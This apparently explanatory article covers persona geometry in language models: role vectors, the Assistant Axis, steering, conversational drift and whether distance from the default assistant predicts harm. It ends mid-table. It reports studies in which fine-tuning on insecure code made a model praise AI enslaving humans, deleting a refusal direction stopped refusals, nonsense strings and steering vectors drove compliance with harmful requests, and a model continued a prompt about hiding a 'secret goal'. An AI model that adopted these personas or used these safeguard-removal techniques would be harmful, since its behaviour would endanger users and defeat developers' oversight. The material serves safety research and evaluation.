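# Distance between an AI assistant's default persona and dangerous personas as a measure of risk

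## What a persona is inside a language model and how distance between personas is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same model can answer a tax question politely and carefully, or write as a pirate, a therapist or a demon if asked. A persona is a character that a model can speak and act as. Researchers can record a model's internal activity while it plays each persona, treat the recordings as points in a space, and measure the distances between them. Some take the distance between a chat model's ordinary persona and its harmful ones as a sign of how easily the model could start behaving dangerously.

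### From text prediction to the default assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of books, news articles, code and web forums. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this stage produces characters as a by-product. For example, in a story where Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants for himself, a plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. To predict such text well, a model must represent people with goals and temperaments. It learns many of them from its training data, including fictional villains and fictional AI systems.

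A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful answer. Developers now use post-training, in which they run the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the default assistant, the persona a chat model shows when nobody asks it to play another. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares post-training to choosing one character from an enormous cast and putting it centre stage. The model can still adopt other personas, and a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour,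 can call one up.

On this account, the assistant is a character and the model is the machinery that produces it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether a model could have some agency that belongs to no character. Researchers can measure personas in either case, as long as the model's internal activity differs consistently between characters.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

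The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original list and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update at layer l as

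h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the activation, the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a question carries information about the whole question.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. In large models the count can reach the tens of thousands. An activation is therefore a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a single coordinate is hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and the matrices that read and write it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. Rotation changes the individual coordinates but preserves lengths and angles, which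 is one reason to compare personas by distance and direction.

### How researchers make a role vector

A role vector is the average activation over many responses in which the model plays one role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed method for computing role vectors, which they applied to 275 roles. For each role, they used a language model to write five system prompts telling the target model to be that character. The target model answered the same 240 questions for every role, once under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They chose questions that a diplomat and a grouch, for example, would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

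Models do not always adopt the role they are assigned, so a second language model read each response and judged whether the target had fully taken on the role, had shown some of its traits while still calling itself an AI, or had not played it. Lu and colleagues discarded responses that did not play the role, treated full and partial role-play separately, and dropped any set with fewer than ten responses. For the remaining responses, they recorded the residual stream at a middle layer for every token of the answer and took the mean.

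Averaging is important because an activation during an answer about ransomware or gardening carries a lot of information about the topic, and only part of it reflects who is speaking. When Lu and colleagues looked at assistant responses from a large collection of real chats, the dimensions along which personas differ accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. They suggest that most of the rest reflects content and syntax. Because every role answers the same questions, much of the subject matter cancels out when the averages are compared.

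The default assistant gets a vector by the same route. Lu and colleagues asked the same 240 questions with four neutral system prompts, such as an instruction to respond as itself, and once with no system prompt. Subtracting the average of the role vectors from the default assistant's average activation gives the Assistant Axis, a direction that points from role-play in general towards the assistant:

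v = a − r̄

where a is the assistant's vector and r̄ is the mean of the role vectors.

Other groups build their vectors differently. To find a direction for compliance, Zhong and Li wrote eight instructions that call for the trait and eight that call for its opposite, paired each with 15 questions, and filtered the responses for trait and coherence. They then subtracted one set's average activation from the other's, using activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The result is a direction with no fixed position in the space, unlike a role vector such as the demon's, which is a position whose distance from the assistant can be measured. The distance from the assistant to "compliance" is undefined until someone chooses a starting point for the direction.

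Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a cloud of such points by finding the direction in which they spread most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on, until a handful of directions, called components, accounts for most of the variation. The components aren't chosen in advance to represent anything, so a person has to interpret each one by looking at which roles sit at its two ends. Lu and colleagues found that the first component in their models ran roughly from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones. They still recommend computing the Assistant Axis by subtraction, because the first component may not have that meaning in other models.

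### Steering and the refusal direction

Recordings show that a pattern of activity accompanies a behaviour. To find out whether the pattern helps produce the behaviour, researchers change it and watch what happens. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the standard form,

h̃ = h + αv

in which α sets the strength. The later layers then work on the altered activation, and the parameters stay as they were. The reverse operation deletes a direction: it subtracts from h whatever part of h lies along v. Steering usually needs less data than further training and costs little to run, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). It is also a blunt tool. The same vector can have different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, because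 the outcome depends on the activation it meets and on what the later layers do with the sum.

Safety researchers have paid special attention to the refusal direction, which separates a model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones and affects whether the model refuses. Zhong and Li computed it by averaging the last-token activations over 450 harmful requests and over 450 harmless ones, then taking the difference between the two averages. The method comes from Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that deleting this one direction makes a chat model stop refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), however, reviews studies that trace refusal to several independent directions. Zhao and colleagues also found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. They took harmless requests, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, and added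 a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along a harmfulness direction pushed the model towards answering yes. Steering along the refusal direction still produced a "No", which is both the standard opening of a refusal and the correct answer to the question.

Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis in two models, even though the default assistant is the persona that refuses. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions, was −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the layer where they measured it, activations can therefore move a long way along the Assistant Axis with little direct change in their refusal component, though later layers may still link the two.

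### Three ways to measure how far apart two personas are

Write the assistant's vector as a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) and a role's vector as r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ). Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

d(a, r) = √[(a₁ − r₁)² + (a₂ − r₂)² + … + (aₙ − rₙ)²]

Cosine distance ignores length and compares only the directions in which the two vectors point from the origin:

c(a, r) = 1 − (a · r) / (‖a‖ ‖r‖)

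The cosine distance between vectors a and r is 1 − (a · r)/(‖a‖‖r‖), where a · r is a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Unlike Euclidean distance, it depends on where the origin is.

Projection gives the position of a vector along one chosen direction, such as the Assistant Axis v:

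p(r) = (r · v) / ‖v‖

The difference between p(a) and p(r) is then the distance between the two personas along the axis, which does not include any differences at right angles to the axis.

A small invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, with the assistant at (3, 4), a tutor at (2, 11), a demon at (3, −1) and a pirate at (0, 2). The average of the three roles is (1.67, 4), so the Assistant Axis is (3, 4) − (1.67, 4) = (1.33, 0). This axis points along the first coordinate, so each persona's projection onto it is the persona's first number.

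| Persona | Vector | Euclidean distance from assistant | Cosine distance from assistant | Projection on the axis | Gap from assistant on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tutor | (2, 11) | 7.07 | 0.11 | 2 | 1 |
| Demon | (3, −1) | 5.00 | 0.68 | 3 | 0 |
| Pirate | (0, 2) | 3.61 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 |

The tutor is farthest from the assistant by Euclidean distance, the demon by cosine distance and the pirate by projection. Each role is also nearest on one of the other measures. The tutor's vector points almost the same way as the assistant's but is more than twice as long, a difference in length that affects Euclidean distance but not cosine distance. The demon differs from the assistant only in the second coordinate, which is at right angles to the axis, so projection alone cannot distinguish them.

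The gap between two personas along the axis can never exceed the Euclidean distance between them, so personas with a large gap must be far apart. They may also be far apart when the gap is small, and this matters more in spaces with many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a persona could differ from the assistant in 4,095 independent directions without any change in its projection onto the axis.

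### Emergent misalignment

The measures so far compare characters inside a finished model. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can change the default assistant itself. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples becomes broadly harmful. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026; preprint February 2025) reported this result. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it.

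The model learned the task and produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on test problems. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. In some answers, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

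Betley and colleagues ran controls to see what in the data was responsible. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. They concluded that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters, and that bad code alone does not explain the change. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models, in contrast, typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones, so testing only whether a model still refuses would have missed much of the problem.

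### Three quantities that share the name "distance"

Writers use "distance from the assistant" to mean at least three different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Static distance is the distance between the default assistant and a given role vector in one fixed model. It is d(a, r), or its cosine or projection counterpart, and it stays the same until someone changes the model's parameters. A developer could compute it before release. It could show whether models are easier to push into harmful behaviour when their demon persona lies closer to their assistant, or whether, within one model, the nearer harmful personas are easier to bring out.

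Drift is movement of the model's current activations away from the default assistant during a conversation. Lu and colleagues track it by averaging the activations over the model's response in each turn and projecting the average onto the Assistant Axis. With h̄(t) for the average at turn t,

drift(t) = [(h̄(t) − a) · v] / ‖v‖

and a negative value means movement away from the assistant. The parameters do not change, and a fresh conversation begins again from the default. Drift could tell an operator whether this particular conversation is leaving the assistant's usual range, perhaps early enough to step in. It need not track static distance. A model might keep its demon a long way from its assistant and still cover most of that ground in ten turns, if ordinary conversation moves it in large steps.

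Fine-tuning shift is the change in a persona's vector caused by further training. Researchers measure it by running the same prompts and questions through the model before and after that training, which gives a′ − a for the assistant and r′ − r for a role. They could use it to check whether training has changed the character users meet by default, and whether the change points towards a harmful persona. These are natural questions to ask about a model such as Betley and colleagues' GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code.

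The shift and the static distance are connected, because the new separation between assistant and role is the old one plus the difference between their shifts:

a′ − r′ = (a − r) + [(a′ − a) − (r′ − r)]

If training moves the assistant and the demon by the same vector, the term in square brackets is zero and the Euclidean distance between them stays the same, however far they move. A developer who compared that distance before and after fine-tuning would see no change, even if the new assistant were at the demon's old position.

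## The argument that distance from the assistant indicates risk

If a chat model represents its assistant and demon personas as two points, one might argue that the model is safer when the points are farther apart. No published work seems to propose this static distance as a finished risk metric, so the argument below is reconstructed from research on persona space. Its main source is the Assistant Axis study, in which Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model to the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there. They track how far the model drifts from that region. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a public summary of the study, also proposes monitoring drift in live conversations, but it doesn't mention scoring a model by its distance from the demon persona. In earlier related work, *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues used only the geometry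 of a persona's steering vector to predict how the persona would affect refusal, but their personas were characters that the model attributed to the user.

The argument has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour depends on which persona is active.
2. Personas that lie close together behave alike.
3. Prompts, conversations and training move the model through the space of personas.
4. A longer move needs a stronger push.

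Conclusion: the static distance from the default assistant to a harmful persona measures how hard it is to push the model into that persona.

A push away from the assistant persona can be a system prompt, an hour of persuasion, a steering vector or a round of fine-tuning. These have no common unit, so anyone who uses the argument has to say which kind of push they mean and how they measure it. A developer can compute vectors for a few hundred named roles at most, and a model could take on a harmful persona that nobody named. The argument therefore assumes that close personas behave alike, so that a named role such as the demon can represent the unnamed ones around it.

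### A separate claim about drift

Lu and colleagues report a moderate correlation between how far a model's activations have drifted from its assistant persona and how likely the model is to do harm. This does not show that a model is hard to corrupt if its dangerous persona is far from its assistant persona, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

Two hypothetical models show that either claim can be true without the other. The table lists each persona's distance from the assistant and how many persuasive messages it takes to bring that persona out.

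| Persona | Harmful | Distance in model A | Messages needed in A | Distance in model B | Messages needed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | Yes | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Demon | Yes | 6 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Poet | No | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Angel | No | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

In model A, static distance perfectly predicts how much effort it takes to reach a persona. Drift doesn't indicate harm, however, because the conversations that end up farthest from the assistant are with harmless personas, a poet and an angel. In model B, the farthest conversations are the harmful ones, so an operator would benefit from monitoring drift. But static distance is useless as a measure of resistance in model B, because one message is enough to reach any persona.

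### The persona selection model

The best-developed support for the premise that behaviour depends on the active persona is the theory that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. Pre-training, on this theory, gives a model a probability distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about what the assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training updates the distribution and treats each training example as evidence. Hypotheses under which the assistant would have given that answer gain probability, and the others lose it. In symbols,

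P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer | question, persona)

A distribution over versions of the assistant remains, so chance and the content of a conversation still affect which one appears. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting the system's behavior by asking what the assistant, as the model now represents it, would do.

An example with invented numbers shows how this accounts for emergent misalignment. Suppose a model assigns 1% probability to a malicious assistant and 99% to a conscientious one. The malicious assistant would put a security hole in its code half the time, and the conscientious one would do so 1% of the time. One training example with a security hole raises the probability of the malicious assistant from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would be about equally likely to write it, so the probability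 would stay at about 1%. Real training is far more gradual, but the direction of the effect matches Betley and colleagues' results in both the main experiment and the control.

Marks and colleagues collect other evidence. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a stock ambition of AI villains that post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded. Researchers also have causal evidence, because injecting internal features that respond to sycophantic people in ordinary text into the assistant's activations makes it sycophantic. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pre-training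 may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look more favourable to their theory than it is.

The persona selection model covers the probabilities of personas but not the distances between them. A persona could be far from the assistant in activation space and still become the most probable speaker after one well-chosen prompt. The theory therefore supports the start of the argument for static distance, but the later steps need separate support.

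### Where the persona selection model stops

Marks and colleagues list several things they do not claim, including that the assistant is one coherent character. This matters for measuring distance because, if post-training produces a distribution of assistants, the default assistant's vector is an average. Two models with the same average could differ in how often they produce an assistant much closer to the demon.

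Marks and colleagues also do not claim that a model always stays in character or plays the character well. Some assistants, when asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times, eventually produce text that resembles raw training data. Researchers have also used automated search to find nonsense strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suspect that such a string exploits a bug in the model, which keeps simulating the assistant but does it badly. If so, the attack could succeed however far the dangerous persona is from the assistant, because the model never has to adopt that persona.

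They are uncertain how much personas explain, and they consider a range of views, from the model being a neutral simulator whose characters hold all the goals to the model having goals of its own and wearing the assistant as a mask. One of their intermediate cases is a particular problem for static distance. In it, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If a developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system as a whole would then mislead users although neither character lies, and measuring the distance to a "liar" persona would not reveal it.

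A coin-flip experiment shows that the assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user would ask for a simple dice probability if the coin came up heads, and for a script to work out how to poison a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found the same bias in most of the post-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models he tested, and little or none in their base models. The bias also changed after fine-tuning that did not train on user messages; Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards the harmful outcome after narrow training on reckless advice about extreme sports or finance.

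Nguyen suggests that the assistant's character may affect how the model represents other speakers, or that post-training may have put the preference into the predictor itself. If the second explanation is right, part of the model's behaviour would not depend on which persona is active, and a distance between personas would not measure that part. His results don't show which explanation is right.

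Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training runs could make models less persona-like, though they saw no sign of this during 2025, when such training grew substantially. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), is more sceptical and calls persona theory incomplete for both present and future systems.

### Neighbouring personas and the route between them

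The premise that close personas behave alike has some support among personas near the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the roles most similar to the default assistant include the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer, as one would hope. The fool, the zealot and the narcissist are among the least similar in two of their three models. A fool and a narcissist pose different risks, but a developer could not distinguish them by distance from the assistant alone.

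Lu and colleagues found the angel and the demon about equally far from the assistant, although the demon leads to more harm. This is compatible with the premise, since two points can be equally far from a third and very far from each other. But on the Assistant Axis alone, the angel and the demon would appear close together. A persona's safety can also depend on how the model is made to adopt it. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that on one Llama model, a conscientious and agreeable character was the safest when induced by example dialogues and the least safe when induced by steering.

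There is good evidence that prompts and conversations move a model's activations. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages from long conversations into numerical summaries of their meaning. From the latest message alone, they could predict much of where the next response would land on the Assistant Axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but very little of the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). The model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, so the model seems to jump between positions more than it moves gradually, although each message also depends on the conversation before it. A long distance from a dangerous persona therefore offers protection only if long jumps take unusually strong messages.

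### Unequal responses to a push

The premise that a longer move needs a stronger push is true if a model responds equally in every direction. Suppose it doesn't. Put the assistant at (0, 0), a saboteur at (3, 0) and a demon at (0, 8), and let the push be a number of persuasive messages. Post-training has made this invented model wary of anything that looks like sabotage, so each message moves it only 0.5 units along the first coordinate. Nobody trained it to be wary of theatrical role-play, and each message moves it 4 units along the second. In general,

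push needed = distance ÷ response per message

Reaching the saboteur takes 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 messages, and reaching the demon takes 8 ÷ 4 = 2. The demon is more than twice as far away but takes a third as many messages to reach. A developer who looked only at distance would spend the safety budget on preventing the saboteur.

In the example, the model responds eight times as strongly in its most responsive direction as in its least, so a persona is certain to be harder to reach than a nearer one only if it is more than eight times as far away. If the strongest and weakest responses differed by only 10%, distance would rank most personas correctly.

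Real models respond much more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply a model's next-token behaviour curves as a steering vector changes in different directions. Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. Curvature is not the same as response per message, so these ratios can't replace the eight in the example, and the study did not involve distances between personas. Still, the results make it very unlikely that models respond equally in all directions.

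Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, come closer to the question. They built vectors for 53 traits in two models and steered with up to 2.5 times each vector. Traits with longer vectors were therefore steered proportionally harder, so if effort depended on length alone, traits that had room to increase should have responded about equally. But in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, seven of 18 general traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, were weak by default and grew under steering, while four others were also weak and barely changed. In Qwen3-8B, none of the general traits resisted in this way. The test is indirect because each vector runs from the opposite of a trait to the trait, rather than from the assistant to the trait.

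The standard method produced no vector for a nineteenth trait, evil, in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the examples needed to compute one. Zeng and colleagues then took an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model, and it worked on the original. With the standard method alone, the most important distance would have been missing, and its absence would not have meant that the model was safe.

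A model's response to an intervention also depends on its starting persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), one steering vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95% when the system prompt called for an evil persona. The same vector at the same strength produced 45% compliance under the default assistant, whose answers showed no sign of an evil character. A developer therefore can't measure the response only at the default assistant and assume it will be the same for personas closer to the dangerous one.

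*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) warns that high variance in a model's activations along some direction does not imply that its output is especially sensitive, or especially insensitive, along that direction. This is a reason not to infer these responses from the map of role vectors, for example by assuming that models respond most in the directions where personas spread out most.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer the closest thing to a formula for the push a persona needs. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of a persona's probability divided by the probability of its absence, which is zero when the two are equally likely. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier symbols, their model is

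log-odds = g·m + b + γNᵏ

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of steering, and g is the response to it. N is the number of example exchanges in the prompt in which the assistant already answers as the persona, and γ sets how much they count. Because k is below 1, each further example adds less. With no examples, the persona takes over at m = −b/g. A persona with b = −2 and g = 0.5 therefore takes over at m = 4. A persona with b = −6 and g = 3 starts out much less likely but takes over at m = 2.

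Distance does not appear in the formula. It could serve as a substitute if distant personas also had low starting odds and the response was similar for all of them, but nobody has shown either. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, by asking models whether they would say certain things. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also predicted how many examples would shift the model into a persona. The shift tends to be sudden, so a model can look stable until shortly before it changes. The evidence comes from small models and yes-or-no questions. The fit breaks down when steering is very strong, and in one model steering had no clear effect.

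The premise that longer moves are harder may sometimes be backwards. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, when a model's activations for two opposite behaviours are clearly separated along the line between their averages, a shift along that line is more likely to flip the model from one to the other. The idealised derivation by Bigelow and colleagues also supports this. In it, the response g grows with the square of the vector's length, so from equal starting odds a longer vector needs a shorter push. Clear separation differs from distance, since two tight clusters can be close together and still easy to tell apart. But training a model to keep its assistant and its demon far apart might also give an attacker a more reliable way to switch between them.

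## Evidence from the Assistant Axis study

Lu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model becomes riskier as it moves away from its assistant persona. They mapped the personas of three chat models, tested whether harmful answers were more common farther from the assistant persona, and then changed the models' activations to see whether their behaviour changed too. The study came out in January 2026 and was accepted at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The models were Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Anyone can download these models, so outside researchers can read their activations.

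### Where the assistant sits among the roles

Some of the 275 roles produced two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors. Each vector contains thousands of numbers, but the vectors vary in surprisingly few ways. The first four principal components account for 70% of the variation among them in Gemma, the first eight in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama.

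Lu and colleagues located the default assistant by scaling each component so that the role with the lowest projection was at 0 and the role with the highest was at 1. The assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the middle. The assistant is therefore extreme on the first component and fairly ordinary on the others. Because almost any change of role moves a model the same way along the first component, it makes sense to speak of one direction "away from the assistant".

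The first component is very similar across the three models. Lu and colleagues scored how strongly each role pointed along it, and the scores correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The later components differ more. In both Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with the other two models'. Only the first component therefore gives a firm basis for comparing distances between models.

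Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles. The first component again had assistant-like traits (calm, methodical, conscientious) at one end and traits that developers discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter) at the other.

The Assistant Axis, used for the rest of the study, is close but not identical to the first component. The cosine between the two exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. In Llama 3.1 70B, a predecessor of the study's main Llama model, the default assistant did not sit at either end of the first component, so its position at one end is not guaranteed even within one family of models.

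### Whether the farthest roles are the most dangerous

The table lists the five roles least similar and most similar to the default assistant in each model, by cosine.

| Model | Least similar to the assistant | Most similar to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer |
| Qwen 3 32B | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator |
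| Llama 3.3 70B | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer |

The farthest roles are all bad at an assistant's job, or at least sound nothing like an assistant while doing it. A zealot could do real damage, and perhaps so could an "eldritch" being from horror fiction. But there seems to be little reason for a safety team to worry more about a poet, a comedian or a procrastinator than about a saboteur, which is on none of the lists.

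Qwen's more obviously criminal roles stand out on its third component. The hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler are among the five roles at one end, and caregivers and counsellors are at the other. This component is at right angles to the first, and the assistant sits well inside its range. A developer who looked only at the first component would miss the contrast that most clearly separates the criminal roles from the caring ones.

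Even within one model, the ranking also depends on the measure, as in the invented example with the tutor, the demon and the pirate. The five roles at the far end of Llama's first component are the ghost, the hermit, the wraith, the leviathan and the bard. None of them is among the five roles with the lowest cosine similarity to the assistant in Llama, and the two lists don't overlap in Gemma or Qwen either.

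### The test of distance against harm

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the default persona is associated with harmful answers. In the first turn, they asked the model to play one of the 275 roles and answer one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings. In the second turn, they followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack, for a total of 1.21 million combinations. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with a human 91.6% of the time in a check of 200 samples.

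For each opening, they then compared the projection of the model's first response onto the Assistant Axis with the share of the 440 questions that went on to get a harmful answer. The farther the first response was from the assistant end of the axis, the higher this share tended to be, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 (p < 0.001). Position on the axis therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in the share of harmful answers (the square of the correlation).

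The ten openings for each role share a role instruction, so they are not independent, and the effective sample size is closer to 275 than to 2,750. Even with 275 points, a correlation of 0.39 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The relationship was asymmetric, which a correlation alone does not show. Responses near the assistant's end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful answers, while harm varied a great deal farther out. According to Anthropic, some distant personas, but not all, complied with harmful requests at substantial rates. In this test, closeness to the assistant was therefore good evidence of safety, but distance from it meant only that harm was possible.

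The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the instruction for the angel, which described "a celestial guardian embodying pure benevolence", led to fewer harmful answers than the demon's. Both characters are grand, supernatural and unlike a consultant, and the axis reflects those similarities but not the difference in what the characters want. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits, which is a weaker claim than that distance produces them.

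The role instruction also remains in the conversation when the user asks the harmful question. It affects both the first response's position on the axis and the model's next answer, so the correlation alone cannot show that the position causes the harm. The steering experiments below test this more directly.

Averaged over the ten questions, a role's first-turn projection should be close to the projection of its role vector, so the result suggests that roles farther along the axis are, on the whole, more harmful once a model plays them. But the argument for static distance is about how hard a role is to bring out, and the test didn't measure that, because the experimenters used one instruction for every role, near or far. If anything, the result should make a developer uneasy about relying on distance for protection, because the region with the most harmful answers was far from the assistant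 and a single message was enough to reach it.

### Which conversations cause drift

Besides deliberately pushing a model with role instructions, Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation moves it. They had language models play users in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversation, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each setting, they wrote five characters, and a language model proposed 20 topics for each character. One character was a graduate student trying to understand why minor feedback from an adviser felt paralysing, and another was a media artist who treated chats with AI as joint world-building.

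Each setting had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in separate runs, so that the results would not depend on the quirks of one simulated user. The target model had no system prompt.

Coding conversations stayed within the assistant's usual range. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well away from the assistant persona, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted most in conversations about AI and subjective experience.

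Lu and colleagues then grouped the user messages by meaning to see which kinds came before the lowest projections on the Assistant Axis. The lowest projections followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked for a specific authorial voice or disclosed emotional pain. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept the model close to the assistant persona.

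Drift in this sense can be appropriate. A model probably should sound different when answering a frightened person warmly than when fixing a script, and a user who asks for rougher, more ironic prose is asking it to stop sounding like an assistant. The projections show that these conversations move the model into a region that includes some harmful personas, but not how often harm follows. For evidence of that, the study relies on a few individual conversations.

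Fifteen turns is also short compared with the sessions in which models now write software. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for such sessions, suggests that the reassuring result for coding may not hold in longer sessions. It tests four Anthropic models at 12 points along a representative coding session of 9,643 steps and reports substantial drift in some of the models. A wider comparison found drift across 23 models from 10 organisations. The drift appeared mainly in how the models identified themselves and in their tone, so it cannot be converted into a projection on the Assistant Axis. A reminder exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the intended manner.

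### Gradual movement or jumps

Anthropic writes that therapy-style and philosophical conversations caused the models to "steadily drift" away from their default persona. The models' average position on the Assistant Axis does fall over these conversations, but the study's regression on user messages suggests that the models move in jumps. The latest user message predicted a model's next position much better than it predicted the change from the model's previous position.

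There are two simple accounts of how a user's messages could move the model along the axis. In the first, each message shifts the model from its current position, and the shifts add up. In the second, each message sets the position regardless of where the model was before. Suppose a user sends a debugging question, two messages about a bereavement, and another debugging question. The numbers are invented projections on the axis, with higher values closer to the assistant.

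| Message | Position if nudges add up | Change | Position if each message sets it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bereavement | 8 | −2 | 6 | −4 |
| Bereavement | 6 | −2 | 6 | 0 |
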